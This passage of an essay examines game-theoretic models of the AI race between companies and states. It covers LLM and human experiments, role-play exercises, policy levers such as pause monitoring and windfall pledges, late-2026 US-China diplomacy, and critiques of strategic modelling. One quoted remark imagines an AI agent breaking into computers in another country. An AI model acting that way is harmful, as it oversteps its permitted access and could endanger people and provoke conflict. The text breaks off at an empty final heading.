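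Uniform play could still be good. Claude Opus 5 raced in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, which is closer to the equilibrium analysis than people's choices were. Its choices followed the risk so closely that the effect of the rival's move cannot be separated out. GPT-5-nano, by contrast, raced in 12 to 15 per cent of rounds at every level of risk.

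The models' choices in the simulated race also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Describing a company's chief as highly risk-seeking instead of highly cautious raised the share of racing by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. Among people, willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, had almost no connection with racing. The two comparisons are not equivalent, since one changes the instructions and the other measures a trait.

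Pham and colleagues also ran contests with three, four and five players. Racing did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, although Han and colleagues' theory suggests it would. GPT-5-nano raced in 16, 27 and 22 per cent of rounds respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 per cent. This is a weak test of the theory because there were only ten contests for each combination of model, risk and group size.

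It is also uncertain how well the seven models understood the game. The main test of understanding covered only Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the game only 22 per cent of the time. Five of the seven are their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so the results are a poor guide to how the strongest systems would play.

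### Role-playing the race

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began developing in 2018, includes treaties, spying, elections and war, which a game with two buttons leaves out. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies, and try to develop transformative AI over several turns. Players can propose almost any policy, and a facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

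*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. Players rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and they often broke the agreements they made. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. No team delayed its final system because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game and many players already knew about the risks. The best outcomes tended to follow early efforts to build trust and agree on thorough verification.

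These observations are weaker evidence than the laboratory results. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote up their recollections. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also compared experiences along the way, so their impressions are not independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they may have steered the stories. No comparison group played under different rules.

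The game's rules may have produced some of these patterns. Teams had victory conditions, and after a treaty the facilitator secretly asked each side whether it wanted to cheat. The game also ended after four or five hours, so nobody could punish a promise broken on the final turn. The exercise is more useful for finding possibilities that a simple model omits, such as an attack by the loser, than for estimating how likely they are.

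### From volunteers to executives

None of these studies observed executives or officials making decisions for their own organisations. Intelligence Rising came closest, because people who worked in AI development or governance made up most of the players in at least ten games. But they had nothing at stake beyond the game, and the Prolific volunteers stood to gain or lose a few pounds. A chief executive has far more to lose from a bad decision, and has lawyers, directors and investors who can object to it. More deliberation might have reduced the racing at 90 per cent risk, where restraint was clearly the better choice, though pressure from investors might have increased it.

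The experiment also differs from a race with a shared hazard, in which a company that falls behind is still exposed to the leader's mistakes. Players who raced in the experiment endangered only themselves, and falling behind was a way to stay safe. The experiment cannot show how people would weigh harm to others, or whether they would hang back if doing so would not protect them from the leader's mistakes. The volunteers also read that they were competing for supremacy, and such wording can change how people play.

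Volunteers' tendency to match a rival's last move is the finding most likely to hold for companies, because researchers have seen it in many other repeated games. Companies also have a practical reason to behave this way, since a competitor's release is easier to observe than its intentions. If they do, one hurried release could set off others, and visible restraint could spread in the same way. But experiments with volunteers are weak evidence of how large the effect would be among companies.

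AI companies plausibly choose everyday practices, such as how long to test a product, by imitating each other, because they can see many examples and their results. But imitation is a poor way to learn about rare disasters. Developers in Han and colleagues' model compare average payoffs, which already include the risk of a setback, whereas real companies see only what has happened so far. If each hurried release had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the first ten would all go well 60 per cent of the time, and companies that copied success would learn to hurry. Governments have even fewer examples to learn from, and if the first disaster is large enough, nobody will be able to copy those who avoided it.

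## How do analysts get from an equilibrium to a policy?

A stable outcome can still be a bad one, so to reach a policy, an analyst must first judge the outcome by a separate standard, such as the developers' combined payoff or the risk to the public. If it falls short, the analyst looks for a change to the game that would make a better outcome stable. In Alder and Birch's prisoner's dilemma, both developers would be better off if both held back, but urging only one to do so would not help, because that developer would still do better by racing.

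An analyst can try to change the players' payoffs, what they can see or which actions they can take. If a game has several equilibria, the analyst can also try to change what the players expect of each other. The table applies a simple version of each change to Alder and Birch's games.

| Change | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs: each racer pays a fine of 1 | Both still race | A developer restrains if it is 33% sure of its rival, down from 67% |
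| Information: Alder sees Birch's choice before making its own | Both still race | Both restrain |
| Actions: a binding contract requires restraint, but only if both sign | Both can safely sign | Both can safely sign |
| Expectations: Alder becomes sure that Birch will restrain | Alder races | Alder restrains |

Assurance or better information can prevent a race in the coordination game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is dominant. The contract works in both games because a developer that signs is still free to race if its rival refuses to sign. But the contract has to be enforced, and rival states have no court that can enforce it.

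### Payoffs: the price of computing power

Governments can make computing power dearer with taxes or cheaper with subsidies. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked when this would make a race safer. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a shared disaster less likely. If it spends *X*ₚ on performance and *X*ₛ on safety, its performance is *p* = *BX*ₚ^β, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are

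*s* = *AX*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ).

Here *A* and *B* measure how productive the spending is, α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with it, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by *c*, its odds of safety change by a factor of *c*^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, doubling all spending improves the odds by 19 per cent when θ is 0.5 but worsens them by 16 per cent when θ is 1.5. Raising the price of computing power leads developers to buy less of it, so it improves the odds of safety only if θ is greater than α/β. This condition is hard to establish for systems that nobody has built yet, so a tax on chips could make a race safer or more dangerous.

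The effect of a subsidy also depends on its size and on who receives it. A large enough subsidy to one developer leaves its rivals unable to compete, so that developer can be very safe if it wants performance only to win. A small subsidy can increase the danger. Helping the more careful developer can also backfire if it is more careful because it minds a disaster more. Its careless rival may cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer would give up less safety if the rival received the subsidy instead. Jensen and colleagues found a stronger case for helping a developer that thinks safety is difficult when its rival thinks it is very easy, but only if the winner alone can cause a disaster. They reached these results by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, so exceptions may exist. Their subsidies also cut the price of all computing power, which the recipient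 can use for speed.

### Payoffs: the windfall clause

The windfall clause, the pledge that Bova and colleagues studied, narrows the gap between winning and losing. In the earlier example, where the leader is 0.2 ahead, pledging half the prize raised the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.36. If both firms pledge 83 per cent, the runner-up no longer finds overtaking worth the danger, and the leader can choose full safety. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.83, up from 0.2 with no pledge, and the runner-up's is 0.67, up from zero. Both gain because a disaster is no longer possible and because they value what the donations achieve.

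Firms might also sign before they know who is ahead. If they pledge the whole prize, none has a reason to hurry, and each gets the value it places on the donations. A firm gains by signing if that value exceeds what it expects to get from racing. The next table gives the lowest value at which firms gain by signing, when capabilities range from 0 to 2 and become public once the race begins.

| Firms | Enmity | Risk of disaster without the clause | Firms gain if they value donated money at |
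|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 58% or more of money kept |
| 5 | 0.5 | 45% | 33% or more |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 29% or more |

In these cases, the more dangerous the race is, the less enthusiasm firms need for the good causes. Each firm would still prefer that its rivals pledge while it keeps its own winnings, so Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. They also assume that the winner can divide the prize, which is easier with profits than with military dominance.

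### Information: inspecting a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much monitoring a pause between two countries would need. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both advance, 3.2 if it advances while the other waits, and 0.6 if it is the one that waits. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone will not sustain the pause. Monitoring can, because a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme, leaving the cheat with 1.0 instead of 3.2. If *P* is the chance of timely discovery, cheating does not pay when

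1.0*P* + 3.2(1 − *P*) ≤ 2.5,

that is, when *P* is at least 32 per cent.

"In time" means before the secret programme overtakes the paused leader, which Gan assumes would take 12 months if the programme began when the pause did. Inspectors who take 31 months on average to uncover a secret programme would have the necessary 32 per cent chance of finding it in time. But chips continue to accumulate during the pause, so a programme that starts later catches up faster, and inspectors must find it sooner.

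| Months into the pause | Months needed to overtake | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Just before month 19, the payoff from the agreement falls below the 1.0 that each country would get from an open race. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to almost 32 months. If a country needed two months to restart its programme, the limit would fall to about 11 months. Two countries with equal computing power could not begin such a pause at the original monitoring cost even if one were six months behind, because the follower could catch up in 4.4 months. Freezing each side's stock of chips would stop the payoff from falling over time, but inspectors would then have to find hidden chips as well as hidden research.

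These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. In Gan's main scenario, where a race would end in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart when the other country cheats, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after about six months, and the agreement then holds only until about month ten. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms. Even with perfect inspectors, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so a pause still requires each country to expect the other to comply.

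### Actions: technology in exchange for restraint

A leader might instead offer its rival something for staying out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a bargain, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. The laggard stops its research, and whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either breaks the deal, both act as they would have without it, which may mean racing until one of them wins. If the deal holds, the leader is sure to reach the decisive technology first, the laggard gets useful technology without paying to develop it, and both face fewer accidents.

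The bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it succeeds when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather try to win. If it is three or more behind, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it won't keep sharing.

Offering a laggard cash to stop research can fail where sharing technology works, though in other cases only cash works. If the leader paid the laggard to stop, the gap would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader could stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and return to the race earlier, the leader would foresee that, and the deal would unravel from the end. Sharing technology preserves the laggard's ability to race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep the deal.

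Stafford and Trager point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union first drafted as a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, and by 1968 the treaty also promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. How much the treaty contributed to this is uncertain, since alliances also reduced the demand for weapons, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek a bomb.

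An AI version looks difficult at present. In September 2026, President Trump ruled out sharing AI advances with China because the United States was so far ahead, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. The leader in the model reasons the same way when the gap is too large. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which is how the laggard reasons when the gap is too small. Both players in the model know the true gap, but real governments could miss a bargain that would suit them both if each misjudges the gap in its own favour.

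### Expectations: promises and declarations

A declaration can affect behavior even if it changes no payoffs, reveals no facts and adds no options. In the coordination game, if a joint promise made Alder more than two-thirds confident that Birch would restrain, Alder would restrain too. If Birch expected this, it would want to keep its promise.

However, a developer that intends to race may also promise restraint. Birch gets 5 if it races while Alder holds back, but only 4 if both race, so it wants Alder's trust even when it plans to race. Suppose that every developer planning restraint would sign a declaration, and so would 80 per cent of those planning to race. Birch's signature would raise Alder's confidence that Birch will hold back only from 50 to 56 per cent. If just 40 per cent of the racers would sign, Alder's confidence would rise to 71 per cent, and Alder would hold back. Promises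 are therefore more persuasive when making them does more harm to someone who plans to break them. For example, a government could pass a law that it would have to repeal in public, or let inspectors in before it is required to.

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 required little of its signatories. The Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported that the summit did not aim for binding regulation and that China, which had signed, did not attend the second day. The summit also set up further meetings and an expert panel on the state of AI science, which could help governments agree on the danger.

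### The diplomacy of late 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Both steps aim to change what each government knows. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. He thought one likely reason to use the channel was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. A prompt warning could stop a government from mistaking such an accident for an attack. But neither country can check that the other reports honestly unless they add inspections, and incident reports would not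 show how fast either is developing AI.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for the dialogue was to discuss how each country sees the risks. In the RAND model, such a discussion would help if it showed that both governments feared a shared disaster enough to make mutual restraint stable, but it would hurt if one learned that the other feared it too little to hold back.

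Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

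So far, these efforts aim to change expectations. A promise about military decisions might be enough if each side wants to keep people in charge as long as the other does. But if machines that decide alone win battles because they are faster, each side would be tempted to use them whatever the other did, and inspections or penalties would have to back the promise. Inspectors would struggle to tell whether an officer had weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

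The understanding also does not restrain the race. Three days before the meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Such restrictions could make a pause easier to police. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter gives the leader 13.5 months to respond to cheating instead of 12. But the restrictions could also widen the gap so far that the leader would see no reason to trade technology for restraint.

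Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. Disclosure and outside checks would change what the players know, while a joint signature would mainly affect what they expect each other to do. None of the four aims limits speed or sets a penalty, and neither does the White House accord with American companies. Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much from speeding up. Audits could still make development safer by leading companies to put more effort into safety.

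Independent experts could confirm that a developer had followed a standard without knowing whether the standard was good enough. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The four aims also leave open how one government would check another's secret projects. American support is uncertain. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The compact most needs to slow the race between the United States and China, but it would not bind either country if that country stayed out.

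## Does describing a stable arrangement amount to defending it?

All the policies in the previous section start from a model that lists the players, their options and what they want. Critics of this kind of analysis object that choosing what goes on the list settles the most important political questions in advance. Suppose the players are two governments, their only options are racing and restraint, and each wants to come first. The analyst will explain why the race continues and suggest ways to make it safer. Nobody will ask why these two governments should decide for everyone, or whether anyone should build the technology at all. The present distribution of power starts to look necessary, and the mathematics makes it hard for outsiders to object.

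Defenders reply that describing what is or would be the case differs from claiming that something is good or that someone ought to do it. "No player gains by changing course alone" is only a description, and the philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that premises containing only "is" cannot yield an "ought".

They add that reformers need to know what keeps a harmful arrangement in place. For centuries, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet because a girl with natural feet would struggle to find a husband, so no family could safely stop alone. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that this made the practice stable, and that it ended quickly once parents formed associations and pledged together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. His account explains why foot-binding lasted and how people ended it,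 without defending the practice.

Critics who say that describing a stable arrangement amounts to defending it are combining four claims. Two of them, that a stable arrangement is good and that it is inevitable, do not follow from the mathematics. The other two, that an analyst's assumptions express values and that advice to one player serves that player, are true of some models and false of others.

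### Stable does not mean good or inevitable

A stable outcome can be bad for every player, as in the prisoner's dilemma. This is easy to forget because game theorists call a choice "rational" if it serves the player's preferences, whatever those are, while in ordinary speech to call a policy rational is to recommend it. The political scientist Philip Green complained in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* (1964) that writers on nuclear strategy slipped from the technical meaning into the moral one. People arguing for restraint can do the same. When Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's self-interest, they mean mainly its survival, prosperity and position among other states. A reader could accept their argument and still oppose a moratorium, perhaps because it would delay medicines for people in countries that have no part in the decision.

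An equilibrium is not inevitable either, because it depends on who the players are, what they can do and what they want. A fine of 3 was enough to make restraint dominant in Alder and Birch's first game. If a game has several equilibria, the definition does not determine which will occur.

A forecast therefore needs evidence from outside the model. Abraham and colleagues forecast that incentives will keep favouring faster development until countries design ways to coordinate, based on common knowledge of the risks. They may be right, but in their model incentives already permit mutual restraint if the shared hazard is large enough, and they did not measure how large either government thinks it is.

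### How neutral is "mathematically neutral"?

Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral" and offer it to policymakers as an objective way to discuss the race. This is fair in some respects, since the two states are in identical positions and the formulas favour neither. Readers can also insert their own numbers, which determine whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. The RAND report describes mutual racing as worse for both countries and explores ways to avoid it, so it does not defend racing.

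However, the way a model relates its quantities can determine the result even when their values are left open. In this model, mutual racing is stable for every value the assumptions allow, however severe the hazard, because the model assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger the first has created. The result therefore restates an assumption and is not evidence about the world.

Roussel and colleagues' model is structured differently, and in some cases its only stable outcome is mutual restraint. Both structures are defensible, but if a government read only one of the papers, its impression of whether fear alone could end a race would depend on which one it read.

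The RAND model also leaves out opinions at both ends of the debate. It assumes that one country is certain to develop AGI, so it cannot represent the view that AGI should be banned. Suppose that even careful development carried dangers that no amount of patience could remove, and that these lowered every payoff by 7. The equilibria would not change, because the differences between the payoffs for racing and restraint would stay the same. But if *c* is 1, the payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing would fall from 6 and 5 to −1 and −2. Both states would then prefer that nobody built AGI, but the model does not include that outcome. Abraham and colleagues hope to separate the risks of the technology itself from those that cooperation could remove, but their model includes only the second kind, because every loss in it comes from hurrying.

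People at the other end of the debate think that losing to a rival would mean subjugation. The model excludes this view by requiring the payoff for coming second, *B*, to be positive. If *B* were −10 instead of 2, the head start from racing would be worth 4 instead of 1.6, and the hazard would have to be more than twice as large to make mutual restraint stable. The assumptions therefore exclude both the strongest case for a ban and the strongest case for racing. This makes the model hard to dismiss as propaganda for either side, but it covers only the middle of the policy debate it is meant to represent.

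The report's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma, although the model produces a coordination game just as easily. An official who read only the title could conclude that no assurance from China would ever be worth having.

A model's funding, like the campaigning ties of two of Roussel's co-authors, is a reason to examine its assumptions closely, but it cannot show that any of them is wrong. RAND paid for its model with its own income and gifts from philanthropic donors, including Open Philanthropy and Longview, and states that donors have no influence over its findings. Both of these donors also fund work on reducing the risks of AI, so anyone who expected the money to determine the result should have expected a model more favourable to restraint.

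### Who is left out?

The RAND model leaves out other countries, workers and the general public. This may not affect a prediction about what the two states will do, but it can badly distort a judgement about whether the result is acceptable.

Suppose that eight other countries each gain 2 when AGI arrives, as the state that comes second does, and lose 1 if either of the two leading states raced. With *c* at 1, a state that breaks away from mutual restraint gains 0.6, while its rival loses 2.6 and the eight other countries lose 8 in total, so others lose 10.6 altogether. Including the eight countries changes no equilibrium, since they have no choice to make, but most of the harm falls on them, and they are missing from the original table. If each leading state gave others' losses just 6 per cent of the weight it gives its own, mutual restraint would become stable.

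The appendix to the RAND report shows how easily an analyst can overlook these outsiders. It says a negative value of *c* would mean a net benefit to society, but in the model *c* measures only what the two countries lose. Something that benefited both could still harm the rest of the world.

Sometimes the people left out of a model have a choice to make, and then omitting them also distorts the prediction. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them. Suppose that supplier countries cut sales to any state that raced, lowering each racer's payoff by 2. Racing alone would then be worth 4.6 instead of 6.6, and mutual racing 3 instead of 5. Since restraining alone is worth 3.4, mutual racing would no longer be stable, and restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did. The suppliers would need a reason to give up the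 sales, but a two-player model cannot show whether they have one.

Treating each country as one player also hides who gains within it. Coming first might be worth 10 to a country because the owners of AI companies gain 14 while workers lose 4. If *c* is 2, the country faces a coordination game, because the head start is worth only 1.6. But if the government listens only to the owners, for whom coming second is still worth 2, it will value the head start at 2.4 and face a prisoner's dilemma. An analyst who mistook the government's preferences for the country's would conclude that the national interest required a race.

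Roussel and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their model. Politicians and parties within a country play their own games, and an American president's party, which faces an election every four years, may favour short-term decisions that conflict with the country's long-term interest. Employees can matter too. The AI workers who asked the US government in July to help build the tools for a slowdown were trying to change the game, although they have no moves in most models of it.

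### Whose side is the adviser on?

Good advice helps the player who receives it, but its effect on everyone else depends on the game. In chicken, advising Alder to be the first to commit to racing helps Alder and harms Birch. In the coordination game, advising Alder on how to verify Birch's restraint helps them both. Advice that helps both players can still harm others, as when advice to two companies on keeping their prices high harms their customers.

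Abraham and colleagues' main recommendation fits the coordination game. They want the United States and China to share information and verify each other's commitments, which would benefit both countries if it worked. They also describe their model as a way to find levers that suit "a country's goals", and a reader who wanted the United States to win could use the same formulas to work out how far to cut China's chance of coming first. The mathematics does not determine which use a government will choose, so the adviser has to say whose interests the advice is meant to serve.

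### The nuclear strategists and their critics

Critics raised most of these points in the 1960s against the civilians applying game theory to nuclear war. Columba Peoples recounts the dispute in a chapter of Baylis, Wirtz and Gray's *Strategy in the Contemporary World* (2019). The best-qualified critic was Anatol Rapoport, himself an expert on game theory. Rapoport abhorred the strategists' calm discussion of mass death, but he knew that they dismissed moral protest as idealism, so in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) he attacked their claim to be scientific. He argued that games such as the prisoner's dilemma and chicken grossly simplified the Cold War by assuming two rational players with equivalent interests, when American and Soviet ideology differed in practice. Burns (1965) notes in *Must Strategy and Conscience Be Disjoined?* that the last part of Rapoport's book pleads for understanding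 between the two countries and for "ideological disarmament".

In *Deadly Logic* (1966), Green argued that deterrence theory had "a hidden ethical stance" and that nobody could separate the analytical part of such a problem from the moral part. Green also thought game theory added nothing to an argument already made in words.

Green argued in a 1964 article that assumptions are personal opinions until someone gives a reason to believe them. If a strategist assumes that a nation has only the values that deterrence protects, deterrence will seem rational, but the calculation describes a policy the strategist already supported and does not justify it.

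One of Green's examples is an experiment by Schelling. Without speaking to each other, two people each divided $100 into two shares, and they received the money only if their divisions matched. Most chose an even split. Schelling inferred that the United States and the Soviet Union might likewise settle, without negotiating, on obvious limits such as not using nuclear weapons in a small war. Green objected that the volunteers shared a culture and had no quarrel, so Schelling had assumed the understanding that he needed to demonstrate between enemies. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch made volunteers in similar experiments somewhat hostile to each other, the tentative results went against Schelling's inference.

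A second example is J. David Singer, who favoured disarmament and tried to argue for it in the strategists' own terms. Green thought that Singer made a better case against disarmament than for it, and blamed those terms. But Singer may instead have struggled because the case for disarmament was weak. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to change the disputed assumptions one at a time and see whether the case for disarmament improved.

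In *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (1968), the international relations scholar Hedley Bull dismissed some of the critics' attacks as too scurrilous to deserve a reply, but answered others. According to Peoples, Bull argued that deterrence had a moral purpose because it was meant to prevent nuclear war. Bull also argued that supporters of disarmament were doing strategy too, since their proposals rested on beliefs about what military force can achieve. He thought strategists were no less moral than other educated people, and that those who seemed indifferent to morality often believed more strongly in the moral worth of the American and Western aims for which they were prepared to risk war.

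That last argument counters the accusation of callousness, but it is incompatible with any claim to neutrality. If strategists accepted the risk of war because they believed in Western aims, then their values did influence their advice, as Green had said. The remaining disagreement is about whether those values were right and whether the strategists stated them openly.

Each side also conceded something. Green saw scholarly value in some of Schelling's work and thought it a more impressive guide to practical affairs than formal game theory. Bull agreed that strategists had become too abstract and neglected history. Duck of Minerva's *What to Do About Clausewitz* (2024) quotes Bull's admission that strategists turned too readily to military solutions. Bull called this narrowness an occupational disease of specialists and thought the cure was for critics to argue with them.

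By the 1980s, a new group of strategists had accepted much of the complaint about abstraction and turned to history, psychology and national culture, but their conclusions were not always more peaceful. Two of them, Colin Gray and Keith Payne, considered how the United States might prevail in a nuclear war, and argued that this was morally better than relying on the threat of mutual annihilation. Their example suggests that the values in strategic advice do not come mainly from the mathematics, since advisers who do not use game theory can recommend more dangerous policies than those who do.

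### Taking the world as it finds it

Later critics were concerned more with how theories treat power in general than with nuclear war. In *Social forces, states, and world orders* (1981), the political scientist Robert Cox distinguished two kinds of theory. Problem-solving theory "takes the world as it finds it", in a phrase quoted in E-IR's *IR Theory*, including its institutions and relations of power, and is meant to make them work smoothly. Critical theorists ask how that order came about and how it might change. Cox's best-known line is that theory is "always for someone and for some purpose". *Traditional, Problem-Solving and Critical Theory* (2016) traces the idea to the philosopher Max Horkheimer, who held in the 1930s that every theory of society contains political motivations.

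Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier illustrates the difference. Fudenberg and Koh's model is problem-solving theory, because they take two leading firms as given and ask when those firms would keep to a safe speed. A critical theorist would ask, as Karpf and the smaller developers did, how so few companies came to control the technology and whether an agreement among them would entrench that control. Fudenberg and Koh's result does not settle these questions or depend on how they are answered.

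Cox thought problem-solving theory had its uses. In the same essay, he accepted that practical knowledge requires dividing the social world into separate parts, and that such knowledge is always partial. He objected to treating the limits of a model as the limits of what is possible. Holding the players fixed is a reasonable simplification when an analyst is calculating what they will do next year, but using that simplification to advise governments for the next 30 years favours whoever is in charge now.

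Richard Ashley made a harsher criticism in *The poverty of neorealism* (1984). Neorealists explain the behaviour of states mainly by how power is distributed among them and by the absence of a world government. Ashley argued that they treated the state as a ready-made actor with interests of its own, and so made the existing order look natural. The essay opens with a remark by the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu that the power to impose a way of seeing social reality is a major form of political power. Ashley thought that older realists such as Hans Morgenthau had understood political practice better than the neorealists did.

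Kenneth Waltz, the leading neorealist, replied in 1986 that he did not object to research into how political orders arise or to speculation about different futures, but that people have to live in the present world in the meantime. This is a good defence of asking Waltz's questions, though it does not show that the answers will remain true for long.

A theory that takes power as given can also correct prejudice. *Neorealism and World Politics*, an introduction to this debate, points out that American policymakers in the 1950s saw the world in ideological terms. They could have inferred from balance-of-power theory that China and the Soviet Union would probably fall out despite their shared ideology, and that the United States might then come to terms with the weaker of the two. But it also says that the more seriously people take such theories, the more sceptical of them they should be.

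Critics of the existing order can learn from these models too. In the preface to a new edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalls a scholar of class struggle and nuclear strategy who had always assumed that conflict and common interest were separate, and who learned from the book that two sides could have both at once. Someone working on arms control needs that idea, whatever they think of the governments involved.

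### Fables and theories of reason

The economist Ariel Rubinstein compares a model to a fable, which uses an imaginary situation to make one point about life. Readers accept that a fable's foxes can talk, and they don't assume that the storyteller approves of the foxes. The comparison offers game theorists a way to avoid the charge that they defend the arrangements they describe. Rubinstein denies that game theory can be used to predict events or advise people, but he grants that a good model, like a good fable, can affect the world by influencing culture.

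This defence is consistent, but few of the works on AI can use it. Abraham and colleagues wrote for policymakers who want to compare strategies, and Gan worked out how many months a pause could last. An analyst who asks a government to act on a model claims more for it than a storyteller would, and has to defend its assumptions as true enough for that purpose.

S. M. Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2016) criticises a more ambitious use of game theory, as a complete account of rational action. Amadae argues that such an account leaves no room for people who keep promises or play fair out of commitment, even when they could gain by doing otherwise. The book's history of nuclear strategy also suggests that a theorist's choice of game can undermine the policy it is meant to support. Schelling wanted to defend mutual assured destruction, but he modelled the superpowers' stand-off as a prisoner's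 dilemma, in which each side does best by seeking an advantage. In Amadae's view, this helped those who wanted the United States to prepare to fight a nuclear war.

Game theorists can reply that payoffs may include anything a player cares about, even honesty. Suppose that Alder has promised restraint and would feel a broken promise as a loss of 3. In the original prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is then worth 5 instead of 8, so Alder keeps its word if it expects Birch to do the same. But if the prize grows and racing alone is worth 12 before the loss, it is still worth 9 afterward, and Alder breaks the promise. A person of firm principle would not make this comparison. Game theory can represent such a person if the analyst removes racing from the list of options. Amadae's criticism therefore applies to analysts who never consider that a player might be like this.

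The usual assumption may well be realistic for AI companies and governments, since leaders cannot bind their successors. But this is a judgement about particular organisations, so it needs evidence, and calling the assumption "rationality" obscures that.

### How analysts could answer the charge

Analysts could start by reporting who gains from each equilibrium, including people who make no choice in the game. The table does this for the RAND model with *c* = 2, where mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. The figures for other countries and chip suppliers are invented.

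| Group | Both states restrain | Both states race |
|---|---|---|
| Each leading state | 6 | 4 |
| Each of eight other countries | 2 | 0 |
| Chip suppliers | 1 | 3 |

A reader given only the first row would see two states that both want to escape a race. The full table also shows suppliers who profit from the race and may lobby to continue it. A government that wanted mutual restraint would have to compensate them or overcome their opposition.

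Varying the players and their options would address another part of the charge. An analyst could add a country that controls a vital supply, or let both states agree not to build the technology, and then report whether the main result still holds. The most useful variations are those that could overturn a result that holds whatever numbers the analyst puts into the original model, as the stability of mutual racing does in RAND's model.

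Roussel and colleagues warn that more complicated models are harder to understand and apply to fewer situations. Using several small models would avoid much of this problem. One could represent the contest as between two states, another as among a handful of companies, and a third as a government facing voters and firms at home. A policy that did well in all of them would depend less on any one analyst's view of who matters.

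Analysts could also say whom their advice is meant to help and invite their opponents to fill in the payoffs, which would put Bull's remedy into practice. Duck of Minerva, though highly critical of strategic studies, urges critics to take part, because officials will use strategic theory anyway and staying away leaves it to people whose ideas the critics find repugnant. It also calls on the field to ask who gets to be a strategist and how to count all the losses a choice causes.

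None of this would remove values from the analysis, since somebody still has to decide which groups appear in the table and which variations are worth trying. But readers could see those decisions and dispute them. Green accepted that strategists could be useful as technicians who work out what different views of the world imply for action, if they did not present the choice between those views as a matter of expertise.

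## Can a model of a race help to create one?

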